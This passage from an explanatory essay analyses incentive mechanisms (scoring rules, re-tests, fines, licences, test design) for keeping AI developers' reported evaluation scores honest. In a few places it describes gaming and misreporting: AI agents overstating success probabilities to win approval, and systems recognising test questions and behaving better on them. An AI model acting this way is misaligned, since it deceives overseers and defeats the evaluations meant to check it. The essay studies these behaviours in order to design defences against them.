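If the evaluator saves money by applying the formula to a random half of developers and giving the rest whatever they report, developers gain by exaggerating. A developer's average grade becomes half of 2*rt* − *r*² plus half of *r*, which is highest when *r* = *t* + 0.5. The developer of a model that scores 0.3 would do best to report 0.8. Meir and colleagues prove that as long as unchecked developers get their reported score plus a constant, this formula works only if the evaluator re-tests everyone, even if the odds of a re-test vary with the report. The lottery that Zhang and colleagues studied avoided the problem because a high report earned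 nothing unless someone checked it.

### A rule for noisy re-tests

The solution is to choose the two payments so that the average over being checked and not being checked follows a proper scoring rule. The average has to contain the term 2*rt*, but the evaluator doesn't know *t*. If it re-tests with probability *r* and pays 2*x* to those it re-tests, the payment averages *r* × 2*t*, which is the term it needs. It can then get the remaining −*r*² by subtracting 1 from the grade of every re-tested developer and paying *r* to the others:

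*r*(2*t* − 1) + (1 − *r*)*r* = 2*rt* − *r*².

An honest developer now averages *t*², which is less than *t* for every score between 0 and 1. The shortfall is largest at *t* = 0.5, where it is 0.25, so adding 0.25 to every grade ensures that no honest developer loses on average. This gives the linear mechanism:

- Re-test with probability *r*.
- Without a re-test, the grade is 1/4 + *r*.
- After a re-test, the grade is 2*x* − 3/4.

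If a developer reports 0.6 for a model whose true score is 0.6, the evaluator re-tests the model 60% of the time and then gives the developer an average grade of 0.45. The other 40% of the time the developer gets 0.85, so its average is 0.61. If the developer reports 0.9 instead, it gets 1.15 when the model isn't re-tested, but that happens only 10% of the time, and its average falls to 0.52.

The grade after a re-test doesn't depend on the report at all. Exaggeration is costly because it makes a re-test more likely, and a re-test pays less than escaping one. The evaluator therefore never has to accuse anyone of lying, which would avoid many disputes about whether a gap was deliberate. A developer also gains nothing by making its model fail on purpose in the re-test, because a higher result always means a higher grade. But it gains two points for every point by which it can push the result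 up, for example by supplying a stronger model, so it may be willing to spend money on doing so. (The next section covers this.)

The rule needs many re-tests. When true scores are spread evenly, it re-tests half of all reports and has an average bias of 0.083. With an exact re-test and the same maximum fine, a cutoff rule would have the same average bias while re-testing only 11% of reports.

Honest developers also bear a lot of risk. The developer of the 0.6 model gets a grade of 0.85 or 0.45 depending on whether the evaluator picks it, a difference of $80m at $2m a point. A developer that dislikes risk might understate its score to make a re-test less likely. Small lies also cost little, because the loss is the square of the exaggeration. Reporting 0.8 for a model that scores 0.75 lowers the average grade by 0.0025, or about $0.5m.

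### Paying for less bias

The polynomial mechanism extends the linear one with two settings. A whole number, *κ*, controls the bias, and *θ*, between 0 and 1, controls the number of re-tests. The evaluator re-tests a report with probability *s* = *θr*^(1/*κ*). The grades are

- after a re-test: *c* + (1 + 1/*κ*)*x*/*θ* − 1/(*κθ*^(*κ*+1))
- without one: *c* + (*s* + *s*² + … + *s*^*κ*)/(*κθ*^(*κ*+1))

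where *c* = *κ*^*κ*/(*κ* + 1)^(*κ*+1) is the constant that keeps honest developers from losing on average. Setting both *κ* and *θ* to 1 gives the linear mechanism. An honest developer can expect *c* + *t*^(1+1/*κ*). As *κ* grows, *c* shrinks towards 0 and the second term approaches *t*, so the bias disappears. Lowering *θ* reduces the number of re-tests without changing the bias, but it makes the lowest possible grade worse. The evaluator should therefore choose the smallest *θ* that the limit on fines allows.

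The table below gives the results for evenly spread scores. Its last column shows how many re-tests a cutoff rule would need to reach the same average bias if re-tests were exact.

| *κ* | Largest bias | Average bias | Re-tests, *ξ* = 1 | Re-tests, *ξ* = 4 | Exact re-tests, *ξ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.083 | 45% | 24% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.148 | 0.048 | 51% | 33% | 14% |
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.022 | 63% | 50% | 18% |

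The comparison on SAT scores is just as unfavourable. Even without fines, a cutoff rule with exact re-tests did better than the polynomial mechanism with a high maximum fine. Nobody has shown that the polynomial mechanism is the best possible rule for noisy re-tests, so some of the difference may come from the rule rather than the noise.

Individual grades can also be much harsher than the averages. With *κ* = 2 and *ξ* = 4, an honest developer with a true score of 0.6 gets about −2.18 if it is re-tested and 2.34 if it is not. The average is 0.61, but at $2m a point the two grades differ by about $900m, and only the evaluator's lottery decides which one the developer gets. Few companies would accept that, and customers could not use the grades, because a re-tested model's grade would be nothing like its score. The evaluator would have to publish the report and pay or charge the rest of the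 grade in money.

Negative grades are unavoidable here, because a model that scores 0 in the re-test gets one even with *θ* at its maximum of 1. Meir and colleagues conjecture that without fines, no rule for noisy re-tests can beat a mixture in which the evaluator re-tests a random share of developers, grades them on the result, and gives everyone else full marks. If the evaluator re-tests half of developers and scores are evenly spread, the average bias of that mixture is 0.25. The mixture doesn't use developers' reports, so if the conjecture is true, an evaluator that cannot impose fines gains nothing by asking for them.

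The conjecture applies to rules that must work for every kind of noise and make honesty exactly optimal. An AI evaluator knows roughly how much a 500-question result varies, can tolerate lies of a point or two, and may accept that honest developers lose a little on average. Under those weaker conditions, removing a model from a ranking can deter a five-point lie without a fine, as in the earlier example with $40m of honest earnings.

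### Using the distribution of scores

Meir and colleagues describe one more rule, which they call a toy mechanism, for an evaluator that knows exactly how many developers have each true score but not which developers have it. Suppose two developers have a true score of 0.9, three have 0.8 and five have 0.7. If three developers report 0.9, at least one of them is lying. This histogram mechanism finds the highest score that too many developers have claimed, re-tests everyone who claimed it, and grades them with a scoring rule that gives honest developers almost exactly their true score. Everyone else gets their reported score plus a small bonus.

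Understating a score never benefits a developer under this rule, so developers that really score 0.9 have no reason to report a different score. Anyone who falsely claims 0.9 therefore makes that group too large and triggers a re-test, and would do better by being honest. Once nobody falsely claims 0.9, the same reasoning applies to 0.8. The only stable outcome is that everyone is honest, and the evaluator never has to re-test anyone. The bias can be as small as the evaluator likes, no grade is negative, and the re-tests may be noisy.

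Unlike the other rules, this one relies on developers to predict each other's behaviour, so honesty is no longer a dominant strategy. An evaluator would also rarely know the exact distribution without testing the models. A rough version might still be useful. If independent tests suggest that about five current models can score above 90% and twelve developers claim that theirs can, the evaluator has good reason to re-test all twelve.

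### When the report also decides something else

All these rules assume that a developer gains nothing from its report except the grade. But a safety report may also determine whether the developer can release its model. In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) study this problem for AI agents that ask for permission to act. The agent states the probability that its action will succeed. A proper scoring rule later rewards it for accuracy, but the same statement also determines whether it gets permission.

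Suppose the overseer wants to approve actions with at least a 40% chance of success. Under a quadratic scoring rule, exaggerating by 30 percentage points lowers the agent's expected score by 0.3², or 0.09. If approval is worth 0.09 to the agent, it will exaggerate by up to 30 points to get it. An overseer that approves every report of 0.4 or more will therefore approve actions with only a 10% chance of success. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that an overseer can't separate good actions from bad ones without making approval depend on the report in a way that gives some agents a reason to lie. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, show that a strictly proper score keeps reports truthful only if approval does not depend on the report. They found the predicted exaggeration in an experiment with 540 configurations and repeated it with two more families of open-weight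 models.

The overseer can still make the right decisions if it raises the bar to 0.7. An agent with a 40% chance of success is just willing to exaggerate that far, and an agent with a lower chance is not. Agents with chances between 40% and 70% all report 0.7 and get approval, so the overseer approves the right actions on the basis of false reports. To set the bar, the overseer needs to know how much approval is worth to the agent, but not how common good and bad actions are. If approval is worth more than 0.36, an agent with a chance somewhat below 40% will claim certainty, and no bar can separate the agents that should be approved from those that should not. Lovén and Tarkoma also show that honest reporting returns if the overseer charges the agent exactly what approval is worth.

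The problem would be serious for the linear mechanism, where a lie also costs the square of the exaggeration. If release is worth $10m to a developer, that is 0.05 of a $200m scale. The square root of 0.05 is about 0.22, so the developer would be willing to misstate its result by up to 22 points to get permission. Raising the bar by 22 points might let the regulator sort models correctly, but the published scores would mislead everyone else who relied on them.

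Advertising creates a milder version of the same problem. If each point of the raw report is worth a tenth as much to a developer as a point of the grade, its best report under the linear mechanism is five points too high, which is the lie in the running example. Every developer would add the same five points, except near the top of the scale, so an evaluator that knew the value of advertising could subtract them. Release decisions are few, and it would be safer to base them on re-tests of every model concerned. The report would then serve only to show what the developer believed.

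### Penalties for misdescribing how a system is used

A company that deploys an AI system may report an accurate failure rate for the wrong mix of tasks. For example, a medical chatbot might fail on 1% of questions about appointments and 10% of questions about doses. If users ask equal numbers of each, it fails 5.5% of the time, which would exceed a legal limit of 5%. But if the company told the auditor that 80% of questions are about appointments, a test with that mix would show a failure rate of 2.8%.

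deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, proposes a scoring rule for the declared mix. The auditor tests 400 tasks drawn from the mix and certifies the system if it fails on 11 or fewer. A cloud provider or app store then records how people really use the system, and the company pays a charge of *λ* times the quadratic score of its declaration. On average, this charge is *λ* times the sum of the squared differences between the declared and actual shares, plus an amount that does not depend on the declaration.

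The chatbot example is another case where a report brings a reward besides its accuracy score. The false declaration raises the chance of certification from less than 1% to about 55%. It misstates both shares by 0.3, so the extra charge is *λ*(0.3² + 0.3²), or 0.18*λ*. This lie stops being worthwhile when *λ* is about three times the value of the certificate. But a false declaration that moves each share by one percentage point adds just 0.0002*λ*. deVadoss proves that under ordinary conditions some small lie remains worthwhile whatever the value of *λ*, because the gain shrinks in proportion to the lie while the charge shrinks with its square.

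The charge can still limit the damage. With *C* kinds of task and a certificate worth *V*, the amount by which a company can understate its failure rate is at most

½(*p*ₘₐₓ − *p*ₘᵢₙ)√(*CV*/*λ*),

where *p*ₘₐₓ and *p*ₘᵢₙ are the failure rates on the hardest and easiest tasks. For the chatbot, setting *λ* at ten times the value of the certificate limits the understatement to two percentage points.

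deVadoss also simulated 500 imaginary deployments with eight kinds of task each, in which the company chose the most profitable declaration:

| *λ* (*V* = 1) | Honest declaration is best | Certification of systems above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4% | 45.7% |
| 1 | 38.0% | 34.2% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 87.6% | 0.2% |

With *λ* at 10, unsafe systems get certified no more often than they would if every company were honest, although about one company in eight still misreports slightly. Making all 500 companies honest would take a *λ* of 939. The regulator gets nearly all the benefit from making lies small, so trying to eliminate them would be wasteful.

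As written, the formula is very expensive for honest companies. Whatever a company declares, it pays at least *λ* times 1 minus the sum of the squared actual shares. For the chatbot this minimum is 0.5*λ*, so if *λ* were ten times the value of the certificate, an honest company would pay five times what the certificate is worth and would not apply. The regulator could refund this minimum, calculated from the recorded use. The company would then pay only for the gap between the declared and recorded shares, and its incentives would stay the same because its declaration would not affect the refund.

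The charge also doesn't stop a system from recognising test questions and behaving better on them. deVadoss suggests drawing the test from real use. The auditor picks a random set of future tasks, publishes a sealed commitment to the choice, and reveals the choice after the system has answered. In one calculation, a system fails 6% of the time, but 60% less often on tests it recognises. If it recognises every test, an ordinary audit certifies it 74% of the time, compared with 0.2% for the sealed audit.

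Both methods require an independent party to see and judge real use, which raises privacy problems for something like a medical chatbot. Use also changes over time, and a company would be penalized for the difference even if its forecast was honest. The evidence so far comes only from simulations and calculations, none involving a real AI system.

### Fees and bets that keep bad models out

A regulator may only need to know whether a model meets a standard. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, design rules under which a developer whose model falls short chooses not to enter the market. The developer pays an entry fee and selects a licence from a menu. Each licence limits the developer's earnings to an amount that depends on the model's test results. The regulator designs the menu so that a developer with a non-compliant model can't expect to recover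 its fee from any licence, while one with a compliant model can profit from at least one. Because a developer that knows its model is non-compliant has reason to stay out, the regulator doesn't have to prove non-compliance.

A licence can take the form of a bet. Suppose a model has to score above 75%, and the developer starts with a stake equal to its fee. One possible bet increases the stake by 6.7% after each correct answer and reduces it by 20% after each wrong one. If the model scores exactly 75%, the stake stays the same on average however many questions the regulator asks, and if the model is weaker, the stake shrinks. If the model scores 80%, the stake typically grows about 17-fold over 400 questions. A developer that falsely claims 80% for a 75% model would at best break even on average, and a cap on winnings would leave it slightly worse off. However aggressively the developer chooses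 to bet, it can't expect to profit from a non-compliant model.

This approach doesn't work for every standard. Singh and colleagues prove that a menu can separate compliant from non-compliant models only if the set of non-compliant test behaviour is closed and convex. Convexity means that a random mixture of two non-compliant models is also non-compliant. Convexity is needed because a licence's average payment for a mixture lies between its payments for the two models, so if the mixture can make a profit, at least one of the models can too.

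Many sensible standards fail this condition, including checklists. Suppose a model has to be at least 70% accurate for each of two groups of patients. One model is 95% accurate for the first group and 60% for the second, and another is 60% accurate for the first and 95% for the second. Both fail, but a service that picks one of them at random for each patient passes, because it is 77.5% accurate for both groups. No menu can admit this service without also making one of the two failing models profitable. The regulator can ban such mixtures, which keeps out some services that meet the standard, or it can switch to a weighted average of the two groups' accuracy, which satisfies the condition but gives less protection to the group with lower accuracy.

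Singh and colleagues tested a licence on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which 95% of the waterbirds used for training appear against water. A model can score well by using the background instead of the bird. They compared a model trained in the ordinary way, which often relied on the background, with one trained to do well on its worst group of pictures. The licence fee was 15 and the maximum payout was 250. After the first 300 pictures, which the regulator used to set up the comparison, the second model's payout grew to the maximum, while the first never earned back its fee. Most of the difference came from hard pictures, such as waterbirds on land.

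The bet worked less well in a simulation of a fairness rule, where it deterred some compliant developers. The rule required the difference between two groups' approval rates to be below 0.6, but the bet used a measure that overstates the difference. A true difference of 0.5 is measured as 0.58 on average, so close to the limit that a compliant developer might not think the bet worthwhile. Compliant developers began to take part only when the true difference was 0.45 or less. No developer with a non-compliant model could expect to profit, so the measurement error put only compliant developers at a disadvantage.

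The method assumes that developers know how their models will perform and enter only if they expect to profit from the licence. An overconfident start-up might pay the fee anyway, and a large company might accept the loss to keep a rival from gaining customers. The regulator would also need the power to limit what a developer earns from its model, which goes well beyond the power to fine the developer for a false report.

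## When a developer can pay to make a false result hold up

The grading rules in the last section assume that a developer chooses what to report but does not interfere with the re-test. A developer with enough money can influence the re-test too. Reporting 80% for a 75% model costs nothing, but a re-test may well expose the lie. The developer could make the re-test also come out at 80% by connecting testers to a stronger model. This is expensive, because the developer has to train and run a second model, recognise when someone is testing it and keep its staff quiet.

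A developer can falsify a result by misstating what the test found or by manipulating what the test measures. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) uses car emissions as its main example of manipulation. Some carmakers installed "defeat devices", software that reduced emissions only under test conditions, so anyone who repeated the official test would have confirmed the false figures.

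### When lying costs something

Even a plain misstatement can have drawbacks for the developer. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) lists three: an audit may lead to a penalty, making false numbers look right takes work, and many people dislike lying. If these drawbacks grow with the size of the lie, the evaluator can use them to tell models apart, because reporting a score of 80% takes a smaller lie for a model that scores 75% than for one that scores 50%.

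The simplest approach is to make lying unprofitable at every score. Lacker and Weinberg (1989), in *Optimal Contracts under Costly State Falsification*, studied a contract in which one party insures another against an uncertain income. Everyone can see the income, but the insured party can pay to make it look different. For many kinds of falsification cost, the best contract that leaves no reason to falsify has payments that stay flat over a range of low incomes and then rise by less than a dollar for each extra dollar. This leaves little to gain by faking, but it also limits how well the payments can respond to real differences in income. They found that the best contract overall may therefore allow some falsification. An evaluator faces the same tradeoff. If the reward for a higher score rises more slowly than the cost of faking one, developers will have no reason to fake scores, but those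 with good models will earn little more than those with mediocre ones.

In Kartik's model, nobody designs the rewards. A sender knows a true value, wants the receiver to believe a higher one, and pays more for bigger lies. Suppose, for illustration, that each percentage point added to the score customers believe is worth $2m to a developer, and that overstating the score by *d* points costs $0.2m × *d*². Nearly every developer then overstates its score by about five points, at a cost of $5m, and customers subtract five points from every report. Nobody is fooled, but a developer that stopped exaggerating would lose out, because customers would take its honest 75% to mean 70%.

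Customers can't tell models apart near the top of the scale, because developers run out of higher scores to claim. If true scores are evenly spread, every model above about 92% gets a reported score of 100%. Doubling the cost of lying halves both the exaggeration and the money spent on it, and only models above about 96% then bunch together at 100%. Kartik proves that if the developer with the best model pays least by reporting honestly, some bunching remains however expensive lying is. When lying is nearly free, almost every developer makes extreme claims, and customers learn much less from the reports.

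### A pass mark above the real standard

Perez-Richet and Skreta ask how to design a test when developers can manipulate it. The evaluator publishes the test and its rules. The developer then secretly decides how much to falsify the model's score. The test measures the falsified score, and the evaluator approves or rejects the model based on the result. The developer wants approval regardless of the model's true score, while the evaluator wants to approve only models that meet its standard.

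Suppose the standard is a score of 75%, approval is worth $10m, and faking each extra point costs $1m. If the evaluator approves every result of 75% or more, developers whose models score between 65% and 75% will fake a passing result. Perez-Richet and Skreta's solution is to raise the pass mark to 85%. A developer whose model scores 74% won't fake a pass, because the extra 11 points would cost more than approval is worth, but one whose model scores 76% will, because it needs to spend only $9m. Every model that meets the real standard passes and no other model does, although many of the passing results are false.

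They call this productive falsification and prove that every optimal test of this kind relies on it. If the evaluator insisted on genuine scores, it could approve a model scoring 80% at most half the time. A developer at 75% can fake 80% for $5m, half the value of approval, so a higher approval rate would tempt developers just below the standard to fake. If the evaluator lets the better developers fake, it can approve all of their models.

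This conflicts with the revelation principle, a standard result in mechanism design. Under that principle, if some set of rules works when people lie, another set works equally well when they tell the truth. The usual argument for it, that the organiser can do the lying on people's behalf, does not work here. If the evaluator added ten points to a developer's score for free, the developer would no longer have to make the payment that keeps weaker models out.

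The method works less well when faking is cheaper. The table uses the same 75% standard and $10m value of approval as before. It is based on three assumptions: true scores are evenly spread from 0 to 100%, developers only fake higher scores, and a wrong decision is worse the further the model's true score is from the standard.

| Cost of faking a point | Pass mark | Approval of models at 75% or more | Approval of models at 70% | Lowest true score that can reach 75% profitably |
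|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1m | 85% | Always | Never | 65% |
| $0.25m | 100% | Always | 25% of the time | 35% |
| $0.1m | 100% | 50% of the time | 20% of the time | 0% |

At $0.25m a point, even a pass mark of 100% isn't high enough. The developer of a 70% model can fake a perfect score for $7.5m and still gain $2.5m. The evaluator therefore approves a quarter of the models that show 70%. A one-in-four chance of approval is also worth $2.5m, so the developer has no reason to fake. At $0.1m a point, the developers of very weak models could also afford to fake a perfect score. To keep out models below 50%, the evaluator has to reject half of all perfect scores, including those of good models. The test is useless if faking is free and undetectable.

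Much of the cost falls on developers whose models meet the standard. In the first row, these developers spend an average of $2m each, and only those below 85% spend anything. When faking costs $0.4m a point, the pass mark has to be 100%, and they spend an average of $5m each, half the value of approval. Perez-Richet and Skreta find that a higher cost of faking never hurts the evaluator but can help or hurt developers, because each faked point costs more while the pass mark may be lower.

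A regulator could hardly tell companies that it expects them to fake ten points, especially if it also fines them for false reports. Customers would have trouble using results that bunch at 85%. The method also assumes that the evaluator knows what faking costs and that the cost is the same for every developer. Suppose one developer can fake a point for $0.5m and another pays $1.2m. With a pass mark of 85%, the first can get a 73% model approved for $6m, while the second would have to pay $10.8m to get a 76% model approved and gives up. Perez-Richet and Skreta cite work by Frankel and Kartik on how differences in people's ability to game a test obscure the quality it is supposed to measure.

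### If the developer can improve the model instead

A developer just below the pass mark may find it cheaper to improve its model than to fake the result. In *Multi-dimensional Test Design*, Qiu and Shan (2025) show that this possibility changes how an evaluator should test for two things at once, such as coding ability and refusal of dangerous requests. Their evaluator's first priority is to avoid approving any unqualified candidate.

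If candidates can only fake, the evaluator should make each test stricter than the real standard and give the tests in sequence, in a known order. Strict tests also shut out some qualified candidates, but a known order partly offsets this by making the tests cheaper to pass. If candidates can only improve, the evaluator should set both tests at the real standard and give them at the same time. A developer then needs one model that is good at both coding and safety, because it can't tune the model for coding, pass that test, and retune it for safety before the second.

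It can be hard to know which case applies, so an evaluator may need to try new questions before deciding how strict to be.

### If the evaluator can see the faking

Suppose now that the evaluator can see exactly how much a developer has falsified. If it can also commit to rejecting every developer that falsifies, it has solved the problem. But the people who act on the results might not make that commitment. Customers might buy a model despite signs of cheating if they thought it was still probably good enough.

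Perez-Richet and Skreta show that in this situation the test should give more than two results. Suppose faking is free and a developer submits 100 models, 30 good and 70 bad. The evaluator gains as much from approving a good model as it loses from approving a bad one. With a pass-or-fail test, the developer would make 30 of the bad models look good. Half of the models that passed would then be bad, which is the highest share the evaluator would accept, and it would gain nothing from testing.

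Now suppose the test gives a strong pass, a weak pass or a fail, partly at random. Without faking, the results are:

| | Strong pass | Weak pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good models | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Bad models | 0 | 10 | 60 |

The weak passes are half good and half bad, so they are just worth approving, and the developer gets 40 approvals. If it disguises even one bad model as a good one, a weak pass becomes slightly more likely to be bad than good, and the evaluator rejects all of them. To get back to 40 approvals, the developer has to disguise 30 bad models, about 20 of which get strong passes. Disguising fewer gets it fewer approvals, and disguising more leads the evaluator to reject strong passes too. The developer therefore gains nothing by faking, even though faking is free. The evaluator approves all 30 good models and 10 bad ones, for a net gain of 20 out of a possible 30.

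In the version with only good and bad models, the best test has a continuous scale of passing grades. It gives the evaluator at least half the value of a perfect test, even if faking is free, and a test with three grades gives at least 80% of the value of the best scale. When scores vary continuously and faking is cheap, the evaluator can also add a third grade to a test with a raised pass mark. Good models are then always approved, though some bad ones are too.

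These results assume perfect detection, which no AI evaluator has. Perez-Richet and Skreta expect the method to work despite some detection errors, but they do not prove it. They suggest that a testing agency could publish its findings about falsification along with each result, or adjust the result itself. An evaluator could do the first by reporting a score of 80% together with evidence that the developer had trained the model for the test.

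### What a developer says and what it submits

A developer can also make claims that cost nothing, such as claims about what customers will use the model for or how hard the test would be to game. *Score-based mechanisms* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2024), a preliminary draft, combines free claims like these with scores that are costly to falsify.

In their most general set of rules, the developer first describes its situation to the evaluator in private. The evaluator then recommends a score for the developer to formally submit, which may be false, and chooses the rule that will turn the submitted score into a decision. Two developers that submit the same score may therefore get different decisions if they described their situations differently. The developer pays for falsification only when it formally submits the score, so the evaluator can ask about the true score beforehand at no cost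 to the developer.

If the evaluator never has to choose its recommendation at random, it doesn't need the private conversation. It can publish one rule linking scores to decisions and let each developer choose what to submit. This suits a public evaluator, which would find it hard to defend giving different decisions to companies with the same score. In several of the approval problems that Perez-Richet and Skreta solve, such a rule is the best available, even though developers waste money on falsifying scores. The evaluator also doesn't need the power to bind itself, because a third party, such as a customer, can make the final decision.

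### Testing the same developer over time

An evaluator that isn't sure about a model could allow a limited release and keep testing. *Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) studies this problem using the example of an employee on probation. In the AI version, the evaluator can approve the model, reject it or keep testing it, and each month of testing costs money. The developer knows whether its model is good or bad, and can pay each month to make a bad model behave like a good one.

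The evaluator can look for evidence of good behaviour, which leads to approval, or evidence of bad behaviour, which leads to rejection. If it looks too hard for either, the developer of a bad model will pay to imitate a good one, and the tests will reveal nothing. Let *a* and *b* be the monthly rates at which the tests would produce a pass for good behaviour and a fail for bad behaviour. Approval is worth *H* to the developer, rejection is worth *L*, and its current prospects are worth *V*. Imitation costs *c* a month and doesn't pay as long as

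*a*(*H* − *V*) + *b*(*V* − *L*) ≤ *c*.

Cetemen and Dilmé call this limit an information budget. Suppose approval is worth $10m, rejection costs the developer $10m, and imitation costs $1m a month. If the developer's prospects are poor, at −$8m, a fail costs it only another $2m, so the evaluator can run tests that would catch a bad model every two months on average. A pass would gain the developer $18m, so tests that look for a pass could produce one only every 18 months. If its prospects are good, at $8m, the two intervals are swapped.

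The evaluator should therefore look for failures when it thinks the model is probably bad, and for passes when it thinks the model is probably good. In the stable outcomes that Cetemen and Dilmé describe, testing leads to correct decisions but takes time. Looking for passes clears good models sooner but delays decisions on bad ones, and looking for failures does the reverse. If imitation is cheap and testing is expensive, the evaluator does better to decide immediately and risk a mistake.

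An evaluator that can commit in advance does better by testing equally intensely throughout, even after it is almost certain about the model. Without that commitment, it would be tempted to stop, as in the inspection game. But the analysis does not count good behaviour during the trial as a benefit. A developer that paid to keep a dangerous model harmless would at least protect its users for that time, so an AI evaluator might sometimes want stricter tests than the budget allows.

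### Why a larger fine buys more concealment

A developer that lies can also pay to make the lie harder for a re-test to detect. *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (Malik, 1990) added this possibility to the economics of crime and found that, because concealment is costly, the highest possible fine isn't necessarily the best one. In the simple model in *On Punishment Severity and Crime Rates* (Friehe and Miceli, 2016), the offender picks the amount of concealment that minimises the cost of concealment plus the expected fine. A larger fine makes each reduction in the chance of getting caught more valuable, so the offender conceals more.

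The following model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. A lying developer chooses a concealment effort, *e*, between 0 and 1, which costs *ke*²/2 and lowers the detection rate from *β* to *β*(1 − *e*). There are no false alarms. Let *y* = *sβF* be the fine that the developer would expect without concealment. Its total expected cost is

*y*(1 − *e*) + *ke*²/2.

This is lowest at *e* = *y*/*k*, where it equals *y* − *y*²/(2*k*). Once *y* reaches *k*, the developer conceals completely and pays *k*/2. However large the fine, the developer's cost never exceeds *k*/2, because it can always buy complete concealment for that amount.

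Suppose *k* is $30m, *β* is 0.8 and the evaluator re-tests 25% of reports:

| Fine | Concealment effort | Detection rate | Spent on concealment | Total cost of lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50m | 0.33 | 53% | $1.7m | $8.3m |
| $63m | 0.42 | 46% | $2.7m | $10m |
| $100m | 0.67 | 27% | $6.7m | $13.3m |
| $150m | 1 | 0% | $15m | $15m |
| $500m | 1 | 0% | $15m | $15m |

A $50m fine would deter a lie worth $10m if the developer could not conceal it, but with concealment the fine has to be about $63m. No fine deters a lie worth $20m, because lying never costs the developer more than $15m. If the fine rises from $50m to $150m, the developer still tells the $20m lie, and the chance that a re-test exposes it falls from 53% to zero.

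More re-testing doesn't raise the ceiling either, because *s* affects the developer only through *y*. Nor does taking back the gain, which works like a larger fine. The evaluator can still save money by fining more and re-testing less, as Becker proposed. If it doubles the fine and halves the re-test share, *y* stays the same and so does concealment.

This changes if the developer can wait to pay for concealment until it knows the evaluator has picked its report. It then pays only a quarter of the time, so complete concealment costs an average of $3.75m instead of $15m, and no fine can deter a lie worth more than that. The amount of concealment also depends on the full fine instead of *sF*, so raising the fine and re-testing less now increases concealment. An evaluator should therefore give as little notice as possible and have developers commit to a particular model file before it draws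 the lottery.

In this model, a larger fine never makes lying more attractive, but it can if the evaluator also adjusts its effort. When concealment makes re-tests less productive, the evaluator may cut back on them. Friehe and Miceli show that the offence rate can then rise with the punishment, though only if the authorities' effort falls. Nussim and Tabbach (2009), in *Deterrence and avoidance*, likewise conclude that more punishment or more enforcement doesn't necessarily deter offenders who can avoid detection. An evaluator that has committed to a fixed number of re-tests avoids this effect.

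### Making concealment more expensive

If the evaluator can instead make concealment more expensive, it raises the ceiling itself. The next table uses the same detection rate and re-test share as before:

| Cost of complete concealment (*k*/2) | Fine that deters a $10m lie | Detection rate at that fine | Fine that deters a $20m lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15m | $63m | 46% | None |
| $30m | $55m | 65% | $127m |
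| $60m | $52m | 73% | $110m |
| Concealment impossible | $50m | 80% | $100m |

Doubling *k* makes it possible to deter the $20m lie. It also lowers the fine needed to deter the $10m lie and makes re-tests more likely to catch anyone who still lies. By contrast, a larger fine lowers the detection rate.

Honest developers have reason to prefer a higher *k* too. Suppose re-tests flag 5% of honest reports, and complete concealment makes a false report look like an honest one. When *k* is $30m, the ceiling is still $15m, and a fine of $160m reaches it. Raising the fine to $500m deters no more lies, but it increases the average honest developer's mistaken fines from $2m to $6.25m. Raising *k* doesn't increase these fines, although honest developers may face more intrusive checks.

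Secret questions and checks on which model is running are the most obvious ways to raise *k*. An evaluator could also fine developers for concealment, but *Detection Avoidance* (Sanchirico, 2006) argues that this sends a "mixed message". Fines give offenders a reason to conceal less, but they also give those who still conceal a reason to work harder at hiding the concealment. The paper recommends investigations that make concealment less worthwhile, partly by exploiting the difficulty of keeping several people to the same story. An evaluator could do this by separately questioning the engineers who ran the tests. *Controlling Avoidance* (Tabbach and Nussim) similarly distinguishes punishing avoidance afterwards from regulating or taxing it beforehand, and finds that regulating or taxing it, where feasible, reduces the incentive to avoid detection.

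One argument for tolerating some concealment is that offenders pay for it, so it can act as a punishment and replace one that costs society more, such as prison (Tabbach 2010). In the table of fines above, a developer facing a $100m fine spends as much on concealment, on average, as it pays in fines. But fines cost society little to impose, so replacing them saves less. And when a developer conceals a false safety score, people go on using a model that is more dangerous than they think.

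The ceiling also depends on the assumption that a developer can buy complete concealment. Suppose the evaluator has an independent source of evidence, such as incidents after release, that exposes 5% of re-tested false reports, whatever the developer does. The cost of lying then keeps rising with the fine, and $400m is enough to deter the $20m lie even if *k* stays at $30m. This works only if the evidence rarely points to honest developers. If it also flagged 5% of them, they would face the same extra fines as the liars, and the ceiling would return.

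## Using penalties and re-tests in one protocol

Penalties and re-tests achieve little unless an evaluator uses both. Lying brings no net gain when *s*(*β* − *α*)*F* ≥ *G*. The left-hand side is a product, so it is zero if the evaluator never re-tests or never penalises anyone, whatever the values of the other terms.

### Trading one for the other

An evaluator that uses both penalties and re-tests can save on re-tests by raising the penalty, as Becker proposed. In Das and colleagues' auditing model, raising the penalty never leaves the auditor worse off, because it can collect as much in penalties as before while spending less on audits. Ferraioli and Ventre calculate how often to verify for given fines, and the smallest fines that keep people honest for a given verification error rate. An AI evaluator will usually start from the fine, because the law sets a maximum, and then has to fund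 enough re-tests.

Penalties and re-tests also make each other more effective. With *β* at 0.8 and *α* at 0.05, re-testing another 10% of reports adds $3.75m to the average cost of lying if the penalty is $50m, but only $75,000 if the penalty is $1m. A regulator that can impose only small fines would therefore gain little from a larger testing budget.

Checking achieves little without consequences. Only 2.4% of deVadoss's simulated companies were honest when a mismatch carried no penalty, even though every declaration was checked. When the penalty was weighted at twice the certificate's value, 62% were honest, and the average chance of certification fell from 48% to 22%. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a lottery that would send some of AI developers' safety claims to a third party for reproduction, and argues that developers have more to lose from fabrication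 as the chance of selection rises. That is true only if a failed reproduction has consequences for the developer.

*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) puts the main quantities into one condition for the case where a detected liar also loses its gain. If *p* is the overall chance of detection and *D* is the extra cost of preparing a misleading report, lying does not pay when

*p*(*G* + *F*) ≥ *G* − *D*.

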